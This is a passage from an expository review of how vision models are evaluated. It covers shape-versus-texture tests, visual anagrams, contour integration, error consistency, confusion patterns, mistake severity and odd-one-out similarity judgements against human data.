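| Undistorted | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The paper's per-level figures for shapes and stickers do not average to these numbers, so those two rows are less certain. It is still clear that enough information remains for a network to do far better, though it may rely on cues that no person would use.

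The experiment also shows how fragile the benchmark is. A single round of fine-tuning raised accuracy on vertical lines from 51% to 94%, much as training on a given type of noise had raised ResNet-50's accuracy on that noise in 2018. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on LAION-C except for analysis, but the images and code are public, so copies can enter later web datasets unintentionally. Developers who report a LAION-C score for a newer model therefore need to check its training data for these six distortions, just as developers of web-trained models should have checked for blur and noise before reporting ImageNet-C scores.

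## Tests that separate shape from texture

A fall in accuracy on distorted images shows that a model depended on something the distortion removed. Most distortions damage both an object's outline and its texture, so the fall doesn't show which one the model was using. Researchers separate the two by making images in which the outline and texture come from different objects, or in which one of them is missing. These tests can show how closely real networks resemble the invented texture classifier, which labelled every sharp photograph correctly without using outlines.

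### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, began with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as a close-up of elephant skin. The pictures covered the same 16 everyday categories as the earlier laboratory study of twelve distortions. The researchers kept only pictures that four ImageNet networks all labelled correctly, so that a network's later answers could not be due to its failing to recognise one of the original pictures.

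They then blended the pictures by style transfer, which adjusts an image until its layout matches one picture and the statistics of its small-scale patterns match another. Blending a photograph of a cat with a picture of elephant skin produces a cat-shaped figure with an elephant's skin. ResNet-50 labelled the original photograph "tabby cat" with a probability of 71%. For the blend, its top label was "Indian elephant", at 64%, and none of its top three labels was a kind of cat.

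The test has 1,280 blends. There are five for each pairing of the 16 shapes with the 16 textures, according to *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*, which reuses them. So the shape and texture belong to the same category in 80 blends and conflict in the other 1,200.

Ten people classified the blends after the same brief display as in the distortion study. They were told that there was no right or wrong answer.

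Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. The calculation drops all other answers. In this invented example, two networks each label 100 blends.

| Network | Shape | Texture | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 60 | 10 | 30/90 = 33% |
| B | 10 | 5 | 85 | 10/15 = 67% |

Network B has twice the shape bias of network A, although it names the shape only a third as often.

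In the test, people had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50 is about 20 points more accurate than AlexNet on ImageNet, but its shape bias is about half as high. Four networks are too few to establish a trend between accuracy and shape bias.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested black silhouettes and edge drawings, and people did much better than the networks on both. This result is harder to interpret. The networks had trained on photographs, so they might have failed simply because silhouettes and drawings were unfamiliar. The researchers relied on the blends because the blends look more like natural images.

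### Training on stylised images

To find out whether the preference for texture came from the training data, Geirhos and colleagues restyled every ImageNet picture to look like a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. The new dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, keeps most of each object's shape, but the surface patterns no longer help predict the label.

One test of whether small patches are enough to classify an image uses BagNets, networks similar to ResNet-50 that process an image only through small windows and cannot relate distant parts to one another. A BagNet with windows of 9 by 9 pixels had a top-5 accuracy of 70.0% on ImageNet, but only 10.0% when trained and tested on stylised images. The ordinary ResNet-50 fell much less, from 92.9% to 79.0%. Small patches are therefore enough to classify many ImageNet photographs but few stylised ones.

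Training ResNet-50 on the stylised images raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%. The table shows how this and two mixed training schemes affected accuracy on ordinary ImageNet and performance at locating objects in photographs (mean average precision on the Pascal VOC dataset).

| Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Object detection score |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 70.7 |
| Stylised | 60.2% | 70.6 |
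| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.7% | 75.1 |

The network trained on stylised images had a stronger shape bias than the ordinary network but scored 16 points lower on ImageNet. In a laboratory test, it performed better than the ordinary network under almost every distortion, except blurring. Training on both stylised and ordinary images lowered mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 69.3% and improved results on 13 of the 15 distortions, but reduced ImageNet accuracy by 1.5 points. A developer who selected networks by ImageNet accuracy would have rejected both of the more robust networks.

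Geirhos and colleagues attribute the robustness to greater use of shape. But changing the training images raised both shape bias and robustness, so the experiment doesn't establish that one caused the other. A network trained on thousands of painting styles might learn to ignore many kinds of surface change without getting better at recognising shapes. "Stylised" in the table describes only the last stage of training, since all the networks started from weights trained on ImageNet.

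### Preference and ability

Shape bias measures whether a model relies more on shape or texture. The score rises if a model gets better at using shape, but also if it gets worse at using texture, as Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) point out in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. A good model might use both cues well and follow whichever is clearer in a given picture.

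One study tested 86 models on a version of the blends in which the conflicting texture covers only the object and the background is blank. Shape bias rose substantially across the models, even though the objects' shapes were unchanged. The increase was about as large as the one stylised training produced on the original blends. Some of it may reflect real use of shape, because a blank background makes an outline easier to see. Even so, a model's score clearly depends on how much conflicting texture the picture contains.

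The test's texture images also contain shape cues. For many man-made objects, the "texture" picture shows copies of the object packed side by side, so a chair with the texture of bottles can contain whole small bottles. A network that answers "bottle" is scored as following texture, but it may have recognised the bottles by their shape. Style transfer causes a further problem, since Geirhos and colleagues note that many of the blended images seemed hard for both people and networks.

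Researchers can also set shape against texture without style transfer. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) describes a test that pairs 100 computer models of objects, each seen from 12 angles, with 100 texture pictures, giving 120,000 combinations. In one version, the texture covers a shaded object, so bulges and inner edges remain visible. In the other, it fills a flat silhouette. Comparing the two versions isolates the effect of shading and inner edges, which most earlier tests neglected because they focused on the outer contour.

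### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) avoid the forced choice between shape and texture. They suppress shape, texture or colour in an image to measure how much a model relies on each. For example, if a network's accuracy falls from 80% to 70% without texture and to 30% without local shape, it relies more on local shape, regardless of which it would choose when the two conflict.

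They tested people and networks in this way and concluded that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape features and have no inherent texture bias. Modern training methods and newer designs, including ConvNeXt and vision transformers, considerably reduced this dependence on local shape. Models for everyday photographs relied most on shape and medical models on colour, while models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture. A shape-bias score from ImageNet models would therefore be a poor guide to which features a medical classifier uses.

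This paper and the one by Geirhos and colleagues disagree more in their titles than in their findings. A network can recognise the local shape of an ear or a wheel rim without detecting where that part sits on the object. In a cue-conflict image, fragments like these can count as texture. Both results are compatible with networks that use small details and neglect the overall form.

In the position paper *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) defends the older view. Kayyam argues that purely feed-forward convolutional networks, which process an image in one pass from input to output, remain fundamentally biased towards texture because of their design, and that more data or altered training images would not remove this bias. The rise in shape bias from 22% to 81% is evidence against this, since only ResNet-50's training changed. But if shape bias can rise without the network using shape any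 better, that evidence is weak, and a better test would directly measure how well the network uses shape.

### Silhouettes with the parts in the wrong places

One way to test whether a network uses overall form is to keep an object's local features but disturb their arrangement. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Local Features and Global Shape Information in Object Classification*, examined the hypothesis that networks are sensitive to pieces of contour but have no access to global shape. Earlier experiments had suggested this. In them, a trained network labelled some plain silhouettes correctly but could not classify glass figurines or outline drawings. When silhouettes had the surface of another object, shape had some influence on the network's answers for man-made objects but little or none for animals.

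In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, Baker and Elder (2022) cut animal silhouettes across the middle, flipped the lower half of each from left to right and rejoined the halves. An altered bear still has a bear's head and legs, but they no longer fit together. The change confused people but had little effect on the networks.

A high score on the altered images is a bad sign in this test. Unlike the changes in a distortion benchmark, this alteration destroys part of what makes the silhouette look like a bear, so a model that answers "bear" as readily as before has probably ignored the arrangement.

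Doshi and colleagues identify two weaknesses. Flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing, and black silhouettes can hide subtle differences in arrangement.

### Visual anagrams

Their own test uses pairs of pictures made from the same square patches, so a model that only counts local features cannot tell the two pictures apart. In one pair, a four-by-four grid of patches shows a wolf, and rearranging the patches produces an elephant.

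Doshi and colleagues made the pairs with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At each step, the program estimates what noise to remove to make the picture look more like a wolf. It then rearranges the picture's patches and makes a second estimate, this time for an elephant. It puts the second estimate back into the original patch order, combines the two estimates, and uses the result to remove some of the noise. The finished picture looks like a wolf with the patches in one order and an elephant with them in the other.

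The benchmark has 72 pairs from nine animal categories. Its Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which a model labels both pictures correctly:

CSS(*f*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ 1[*f*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ and *f*(*x*′ᵢ) = *y*′ᵢ],

where *x*ᵢ and *x*′ᵢ are the two pictures in pair *i*, *y*ᵢ and *y*′ᵢ are their labels, and the bracket counts 1 if both answers are right and 0 otherwise. Random guessing gives 1/81, or about 1.2%. A model that ignores arrangement gives both pictures the same label. It could be right about one picture in every pair, an accuracy of 50%, and its score would still be zero. Unlike shape bias, the score cannot rise merely because a model has become worse at using texture.

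These are some of the results for the 86 models.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel windows | 41.4% | 2.8% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel windows | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labelled images | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on images with text | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels | 84.1% | 61.1% |

The two ViT-B/16 models share the same basic transformer design and are almost equally accurate, but one recognises both animals in 17 pairs and the other in 56. DINOv2-B/14 is nine points more accurate than the SigLIP model on ImageNet but recognises both animals in 12 fewer pairs. The larger BagNet is more accurate than AlexNet on ImageNet, yet it recognises both animals in only four pairs. ImageNet accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of this ability, at least among models in the accuracy range of many modern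 networks.

The best models score nearly as well as people who saw each picture for three-quarters of a second. These models are all transformers trained either without labels, like DINOv2, or to match images with text, like SigLIP and EVA-CLIP.

BagNets also help to rule out the possibility that a model recognises the animal from new patterns that appear along the joins when patches move. A BagNet's windows can straddle a join, so it could use such patterns, but its score is close to chance.

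Another experiment restricted attention, the operation by which a transformer passes information between image patches. When Doshi and colleagues let each patch in DINOv2-B/14 receive information only from patches one or two steps away, the score fell sharply, and it fell most when they restricted the middle layers. Blocking information from nearby patches instead of distant ones made little difference. The ViT-B/16 trained with labels depended less on distant patches.

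Some of the gap between models may arise because the pictures' style is unfamiliar to models trained on ImageNet. Every anagram is a computer-generated painting, and ImageNet largely excludes paintings, whereas web collections contain many. Comparing representations partly addresses this concern, because all the pictures compared share the style. In ResNet-50, a wolf and an elephant made from the same patches are closer together than two wolves made from different patches, even in the last layer. The same is true in the early layers of a large EVA-CLIP model, but in its later layers the two wolves are closer. Across the models, the Configural Shape Score correlated positively with similarity between pictures of the same animal (0.80) and negatively with the influence of shared patches (−0.70).

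This connects a model's use of shape to its learned similarity structure. ResNet-50 labels about three-quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly but groups these paintings by their pieces. *ShapeY* (Nam, Rios and Mel, 2026) is a benchmark based on such comparisons. It contains 68,200 greyscale images of 200 three-dimensional objects from many viewpoints. It scores models by nearest-neighbour matching, which tests how a model groups shapes without relying on its final layer of labels.

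### Shape scores and other kinds of robustness

Doshi and colleagues compared both shape measures with four other tests of the same models. The table gives the correlations.

| Other test | Configural Shape Score | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under five kinds of noise | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Reliance on the object rather than its background | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Reliance on phase, which carries the layout of edges | 0.73 | 0.52 |
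| Range of fine and coarse detail needed for recognition | 0.83 | 0.55 |

The Configural Shape Score is the better predictor each time. Its correlation with shape bias is 0.64, so each measure accounts for about 41% of the variance in the other.

Stylised training, adversarial training and a method that keeps only the strongest activations in each layer all raised shape bias, but they raised the Configural Shape Score only slightly or not at all. This weakens the claim that stylised training made ResNet-50 robust by teaching it global shape. Maps of the pixels that influenced a stylised network's decisions also weaken the claim, because they often highlighted small, richly textured fragments.

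The correlations do not prove that using arrangement makes a model robust to noise. Many of the 86 models are different sizes of the same design, so they are far from independent, and the comparison does not hold training data or ImageNet accuracy constant. Models trained on large datasets may do better on several tests at once. Separating these explanations would require raising one network's Configural Shape Score without changing its exposure to noise.

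### Outlines without their details

A silhouette contains only an object's outer contour, without the fur, eyes and inner edges that remain in anagrams. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks on 240 images from 48 everyday categories. These included black silhouettes, isolated textures such as fur, and pictures filled with many small copies of an object, which keep its details but destroy its overall outline. No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions, according to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, a September 2026 dpa-AFX news report on their *iScience* article. When only the silhouette could identify the object, the networks consistently did worse than people.

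Models trained on images and text resembled people more closely overall, but not when the researchers disrupted the global form or tested it in isolation. Models of the same general type did best on the anagrams. The difference suggests that relating visible parts to one another and recognising a bare outline are separate abilities, and that a high score on one test should not be used to infer a high score on the other.

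In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named the cats and butterflies easily. Most networks failed, with answers such as "crossword puzzle", "window screen", "chain mail" and "nematode". All four are ImageNet classes, so the label list may have contributed. A cat-shaped patch of crosses looks like mesh, and a network that chooses among 1,000 labels has no instruction to name the outline instead of the filling. Geirhos and colleagues' 16 categories avoid this problem because they contain only animals and everyday objects.

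An outline can also be incomplete, as when a fence hides parts of an animal. People then join the visible edges into a continuous contour, an ability called contour integration. In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in 50 people and 1,038 networks, using fragmented black-and-white pictures from 12 categories, such as bananas and shovels. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, which also compares 50 people with more than a thousand models, reports that people remained highly accurate when the edges were broken into many pieces, while most models performed near chance. A model can therefore be useful for classifying complete photographs and still fail when it has to assemble a familiar outline.

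Doshi (2025), in *PLOS Computational Biology*, found that standard feed-forward convolutional networks trained to recognise objects did not integrate contours as people do, but could learn to with fine-tuning. This counts against Kayyam's view that such networks need a new design, at least for integrating contours. The result may not extend to shape in general, because a network trained on one task can fail on a similar one, as ResNet-50 did when it was trained on one kind of noise and tested on another.

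## What the pattern of mistakes reveals

Tests of shape and texture need specially made pictures, but any labelled test set shows a model's mistakes. Accuracy doesn't measure which images a model gets wrong or which wrong labels it gives. If two models each label 80 of 100 images correctly, they may mislabel the same 20 images or two sets of 20 with no overlap. They may also give the same image different wrong labels, as when one calls a blurred dog a cat and the other calls it a bottle.

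Researchers mostly use mistakes to compare models with people. In their review *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) write that predicting people's errors on each image is a much stricter requirement than matching their accuracy.

### Error consistency

Two observers who are usually right will agree on most images even if they work in unrelated ways. At 95% accuracy each, they agree on at least 90% of images, because their mistakes cover at most 10%. Error consistency corrects for this. It is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, applied to whether each answer is right or wrong:

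κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp).

Here p_obs is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and p_exp is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. For observers with accuracies *a* and *b*, p_exp = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

Suppose two observers each label 80 of 100 images correctly. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to be right on 64 images and both wrong on 4, so the expected agreement, p_exp, is 0.68. If they are both right on 68 and both wrong on 8, they agree on 76% of images, and kappa is (0.76 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.25. Kappa would be 1 if they mislabeled the same 20 images, and −0.25 if they never mislabeled the same one.

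Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two observers are equally accurate, kappa is the probability that one copies the other's result, if that observer otherwise responds independently. In the example, one observer copies the other on a quarter of the images and agrees by chance on 68% of the rest. This gives 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.68 = 0.76, which matches the observed agreement.

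Kappa doesn't depend on which wrong label an observer gives. If a person calls a dog a cat and a network calls the same dog a truck, they count as agreeing because both are wrong.

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) applied the measure to convolutional networks and people. Networks of different designs failed on much the same images, but their agreement with people was little better than chance. CORnet-S has feedback connections, and some researchers regarded it as the best model of the primate visual system, but it made much the same mistakes as an ordinary ResNet-50.

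### People and 52 models in 2021

A year later, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) published a larger comparison, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, with 85,120 responses from 90 participants on 17 out-of-distribution datasets. Twelve datasets used the alterations from the 2018 laboratory study, such as noise, blur and rotation. The other five contained sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, stylised images and the blends of conflicting shape and texture. In 2018, different people had seen different images, so nobody could check whether they failed on the same ones. This time, several people saw each image, again for 200 milliseconds and with 16 categories to choose from.

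Of the 52 models, two had a higher average accuracy than people. One was a large vision transformer trained on 14 million images. The other was Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images with labels generated by another model, and it beat people by a wide margin. CLIP scored just below people. The size of the training set had the largest effect on accuracy, more than a more advanced design. Networks trained without labels did about as well as ordinary ones.

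Most of the gap in error consistency between people and machines remained. Klein and colleagues put it at roughly 0.2 in these data, where people's consistency with one another averages 0.43. CLIP came closest to people. Noisy Student, the most accurate model, had one of the ten lowest error consistencies, so a model can outperform people on distorted images and still get quite different images wrong than people do.

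The average combines two different results. On sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, shape-texture blends and blurred images, people were more accurate than most models, and the more accurate a model was, the more its mistakes resembled theirs. On sketches, a few models trained on very large datasets agreed more with people than with ordinary networks. On the other twelve datasets, the best models were more accurate than people, and error consistency with people did not improve as models became more accurate.

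Part of this contrast may come from the measure, because kappa cannot be high when two accuracies are far apart. If a person has 80% accuracy and a model has 95%, kappa is highest when the person also misclassifies every image the model misclassifies. Even then, they agree on 85% of images, compared with 77% expected by chance, so kappa is only 0.35. The maximum kappa therefore rises as a model's accuracy approaches human accuracy and falls as it moves beyond it.

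The models still agreed strongly with one another across designs and training methods. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that models trained on similar data learn the same shortcuts. If so, changing the data should reduce agreement more than changing the design. In support, they report that two copies of one network, one trained on ImageNet and the other on its stylised version, agreed less than a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 trained on the same images. So when several models agree on a label, they may be making the same mistake for the same reason.

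CLIP's mistakes were the most human-like, seemingly because it combined its training method with a transformer. A ResNet-50 trained by the same method did poorly on the altered images. The amount of data was probably not the reason, since Noisy Student was trained on nearly as much. Better labels did not explain it either, because a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with labels from CLIP was no more robust than usual.

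### Newer models and the effect of blur

Later models have narrowed the gap. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports these scores on the same 17 datasets.

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
| ViT-22B | 0.26 | 87% | 80% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
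| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |

Imagen is an image generator that researchers adapted to classify images. Because its scores were human-like, they suggested that learning to generate images makes a model see more as people do. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen shrinks every image to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. When they shrank or blurred the images given to OpenCLIP, a publicly available version of CLIP, its error consistency with people rose above Imagen's, even though they had not retrained it.

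Blur may raise the error consistency between models and people because it imitates the limits of human sight. People who see an image for only 200 milliseconds are much less sensitive to its fine detail than to its coarse structure. The amount of blur that best matched this sensitivity was close to the amount that gave the highest error consistency. People and models may therefore have disagreed partly because the models used detail that people had no time to see.

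Blurring also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the same as people's, which raised the maximum kappa it could reach. Equal accuracy cannot fully explain OpenCLIP's kappa after blurring, because Imagen had an accuracy of 71% without blurring and a kappa of only 0.31. Replacing the blur with an optimised filter gave a kappa of 0.38, but the researchers tested the filter on the same images they had fitted it to.

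The blurred model's shape bias rose from 60% to 96% because the model lost access to much of the texture. Its weights had not changed, so it had learned nothing new about shape. This is further evidence that shape bias measures a preference and not an ability.

On LAION-C's artificial distortions, error consistency ranges from about 0 to 0.4. The table includes none of the leading general-purpose models of late 2026, whose mistakes may differ.

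### When kappa is unreliable

Kappa becomes unstable as accuracy approaches 100%, because few mistakes are left to compare. Suppose two observers each get 990 of 1,000 images right. If they share one mistake, kappa is 0.09, and if they share two, it is 0.19. At 80% accuracy, one more shared mistake would change kappa by less than 0.01. If only one observer is perfect, kappa is zero regardless of how many mistakes the other makes, and if both are perfect, the formula divides by zero.

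A model that made no mistakes would have zero error consistency with people. Wolff and colleagues calculated the best combinations of accuracy and error consistency that any model could achieve on the 17 datasets. The highest possible error consistency is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%. This maximum falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%, so no model can have the best score on both.

Sampling error is also large at ordinary accuracies. Klein and colleagues estimated it by bootstrapping, which means recalculating kappa many times on images drawn at random from the test set, with repeats allowed. In simulations with 400 images, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide, as large as the gap between people and machines in the 2021 data. Averaging over many conditions makes the overall scores more precise, and the gap remained when they reanalysed those data. The ranking of models was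 less certain, because every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours and about 6% of pairs changed order in a typical resampling.

They recommend at least 1,000 images per observer, with accuracy near 75% and no higher than 90%. Strong models often exceed 90% when sorting clean photographs into broad categories, so researchers usually have to distort the images to get enough mistakes. The results therefore describe how a model fails on distorted images. Its rare failures on clean images may follow a different pattern.

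### Confusion matrices

A confusion matrix shows which wrong labels an observer gave, which kappa does not take into account. It has a row for each correct label and a column for each answer, so the entry in row "dog" and column "cat" is the share of dogs that the observer called cats.

These shares are indirect evidence of similarity structure. In the earlier invented example of four clusters, the original model places dogs next to cats, so it will most often label a dog photograph "cat" if distortion moves it too far from the dog cluster. The swapped model places dogs next to cars, so it is more likely to label that photograph "car". Both models have perfect accuracy on clean photographs, but their mistakes on distorted ones could reveal the difference.

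*Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior* (Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues, 2018) compared which objects people, monkeys and convolutional networks confuse. The researchers placed computer models of 24 objects, such as a zebra and a dog, at random sizes, positions and angles on unrelated backgrounds. Observers saw each picture for a tenth of a second, then chose which of two objects it showed, with 276 possible pairs. The researchers collected more than a million responses from 1,472 people and five macaques. For each network, they trained a simple classifier on the representations from its second-to-last layer.

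The researchers first pooled all the pictures of each object to find which pairs of objects an observer tended to confuse. On this measure, people, monkeys and networks shared a common pattern. The researchers then examined which individual pictures of an object were hard. They subtracted the average performance for that object, so that a zebra picture counted as hard only in comparison with other zebra pictures. On this second measure, every network differed significantly from both people and monkeys. The object's size, position, angle and contrast did not account for this difference, and simple changes to the networks did not remove it.

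Both results can hold at once. For example, a person and a network might each confuse zebras with dogs in 15% of pictures, but the person fails when the zebra is small and the network fails when the zebra is upside down. Pooling the pictures in each class hides this difference. Similarly, Mehrer and colleagues found that copies of a single network agreed closely on the arrangement of classes but much less on that of individual images. Agreement on classes is therefore weak evidence of agreement on the images in them.

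### Confusions that run in one direction

Unlike distances, confusions can differ by direction. An observer may label 20% of dogs as cats but only 5% of cats as dogs. Human similarity judgements can also depend on the direction of comparison. For example, people rate an ellipse as more similar to a circle than a circle is to an ellipse.

In *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) measured this in the responses from the 2018 study of twelve distortions. They describe each confusion matrix with two numbers, breadth and strength. Breadth is the share of category pairs, of which 16 categories give 120, in which the two directions differ at all. Strength is the average difference in those pairs, which would be 0.15 for the dogs and cats above.

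| Observers | Breadth | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.712 | 0.042 |
| All networks | 0.535 | 0.141 |
| ResNet-50s trained on one distortion | 0.503 | 0.030 |
| ResNet-50s trained on a mixture of noises | 0.583 | 0.025 |

People had slight directional preferences in about 85 of the 120 pairs. The networks had preferences in only about 64 pairs, but theirs were more than three times as strong. GoogLeNet, ResNet-152 and VGG-19 were more lopsided overall than people, although their accuracy did not differ significantly from people's.

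The networks' mistakes tended to be concentrated in a few categories. For example, ResNet-152 classified almost every very noisy image as "bottle". The favoured category also changed between distortions more often for networks than for people. These concentrated mistakes may reflect how a network responds to noise more than which objects it treats as similar.

Training on distortions reduced the strength of the networks' preferences to below the human level, but their preferences were still much narrower than people's. On a single score for overall lopsidedness, these networks would have looked human-like. Caglar and colleagues also examined 15 newer models, including vision transformers. Every family had narrower and stronger preferences than people, and this included CLIP and other models with high error consistency. A model can therefore fail on many of the same images as people and still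 give different wrong answers.

The breadth figures need some caution because they include any difference between the two directions, however small. More responses reveal more rare confusions, so a single person's breadth is lower than the pooled group's. The result for strength is firmer, because every participant averaged between 0.024 and 0.043, while the ordinary networks and one group of distortion-trained networks ranged from 0.121 to 0.154.

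Caglar and colleagues also tried to link these patterns to how gradually a system loses information as images become more distorted. In simulations with accuracy held equal, many weak preferences preserved more information about the categories than a few strong ones. But in the data from people and networks, differences in accuracy explained most of the relationship between lopsidedness and loss of information.

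### Mild and severe mistakes

Some mistakes matter more than others. *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car, for which mistaking a person for a tree is much worse than mistaking a lamppost for a tree. The paper scores the severity of a mistake by the height, in a category tree, of the lowest category that contains both the correct and the predicted label. The ImageNet organisers' hierarchical error used the same measure.

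The error rate of well-known ImageNet networks fell dramatically over the years, but the mistakes they still made were, on average, about as severe as before.

This also helps to explain why the ImageNet organisers found that hierarchical error ranked models in the same order as plain error. Hierarchical error is the average severity over all images, with correct answers counted as zero, so it equals the error rate multiplied by the average severity of a mistake. If mistakes have an average severity of 7, a model with 40% errors scores 2.8 and one with 20% scores 1.4. As long as the average severity of a mistake is the same across models, both measures rank them in the same order.

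Bertinetto and colleagues proposed two ways to use the tree in training. One replaces the single correct label with "soft labels", which give some probability to every label and more to those near the correct one in the tree. The average severity of mistakes improved, but Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) found in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* that this improvement was often misleading.

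The average severity of a model's mistakes can fall when the model makes extra mild ones. Suppose one model makes 10 mistakes of severity 6 on 100 images, and a second makes the same 10 plus another 10 of severity 2. The second model is worse, but its average is 4 and the first model's is 6. Averaging over all 100 images, counting correct answers as zero, avoids the problem because the first model then scores 0.6 and the second 0.8. Karthik and colleagues found that, at the settings with the lowest average severity, the new training methods had mostly added mild mistakes. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) reports a similar problem on a large subset of ImageNet, where four methods had lower average severity than the paper's own method but made many more mistakes at every level of the tree.

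Karthik and colleagues left an ordinary network unchanged and altered how its label is chosen. For each possible label, they multiply the severity of each mistake by its probability and add up the results, then choose the label with the lowest total. Suppose a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.40, "car" 0.35 and "truck" 0.25, and that confusing the two vehicles has severity 1 while confusing a dog with either has severity 2. The totals are 1.20 for "dog", 1.05 for "car" and 1.15 for "truck", so the answer changes from "dog" to "car". The top label never changes if its probability is above 0.5, but the order of the other labels can. The method brought the leading alternatives much closer to the correct label in the tree, with little loss of accuracy.

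The measured severity of a mistake depends on the tree as well as on the model. WordNet arranges nouns by meaning, so two things that look alike can be far apart in it. Confusing them counts as a severe mistake, even if a person glancing at the picture would do the same. The measure is also a poor guide to how much a mistake matters in practice unless the tree is built for the task.

### Similarities that cause no mistakes

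Mistakes mostly tell us about categories that lie close together. In the invented model with four clusters, cats are 5 units from cars, and no cat photograph is far enough from the other cats to be labelled "car". If the cars and trucks were moved to 50 units away, every clean photograph would keep its label, so the confusion matrix would be identical, even though the model would now represent cats and cars as ten times less alike.

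Even an unlimited number of mistakes would not reveal a model's similarity structure. The squeezed version of that model gives every possible image the same label as the original, so kappa between the two is 1 whenever they make any mistakes. Yet their representations imply different answers about which of a cat, a dog and a truck is the odd one out. To detect that difference, researchers have to compare the representations themselves with people's direct judgements of similarity.

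## Measuring similarity between different objects

Researchers compare a model's similarity structure with people's by asking people which objects are alike and checking whether the similarities between the model's representations match those judgments. Most recent studies use photographs from THINGS, a collection that Martin Hebart and colleagues built around 1,854 kinds of object. Each kind has an English name and is easy to recognise in a photograph.

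### Odd-one-out choices

In the main THINGS experiment, people saw three photographs of different kinds of object and picked the one least like the other two. Unlike a rating scale, this doesn't require people to agree on what each number means. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) used 1.46 million of these responses from 5,301 online workers. With one photograph per kind of object, there are about 1.06 billion possible triplets, so the responses cover roughly one in 700. A later release has 4.7 million responses.

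Nearly everyone would pick the candelabra as the odd one out from a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but a knife, a table and a candelabra have no obvious odd one out. To measure how much people disagree, Hebart and colleagues collected 25 responses to each of 1,000 triplets. A model gives one answer per triplet, so it scores highest by always giving the most popular answer. If 24 of 25 people agree on one triplet and only 12 of 25 on another, the best possible score on the two is (0.96 + 0.48)/2, or 72%. This best possible score is called the noise ceiling, and the estimate for the THINGS triplets was 67.22%. Random guessing scores 33.3%, so a model with an odd-one-out accuracy of 50% is about halfway between guessing and the noise ceiling.

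### From representations to a score

To find a model's odd one out among three objects, researchers calculate the cosine similarity between each pair of representations. The odd one out is the object that isn't in the most similar pair. For example, if the similarities are 0.6 for a cat and a dog, 0.3 for the cat and a truck, and 0.2 for the dog and the truck, the odd one out is the truck. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets for which the model's odd one out matches a person's choice.

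This score doesn't reflect how close the decision was. The softmax function, which also turns label scores into probabilities, can convert the similarities into probabilities that do. Raising *e* to the power of each similarity gives 1.82, 1.35 and 1.22, which add up to 4.39. The probability that the cat and dog are the closest pair is 1.82/4.39 = 0.41, and the other pairs get 0.31 and 0.28. Dividing all three similarities by 0.1 first would raise the 0.41 to 0.94 without changing the model's choice. Researchers can adjust this divisor, called the temperature, to make a model's simulated answers as variable as people's.

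Researchers can also collect judgements by asking people to arrange images on a screen, with similar ones close together. Muttenthaler and colleagues used two such datasets, each with 20 participants. One has 118 ImageNet photographs, and the other has 144 photographs of 48 kinds of object.

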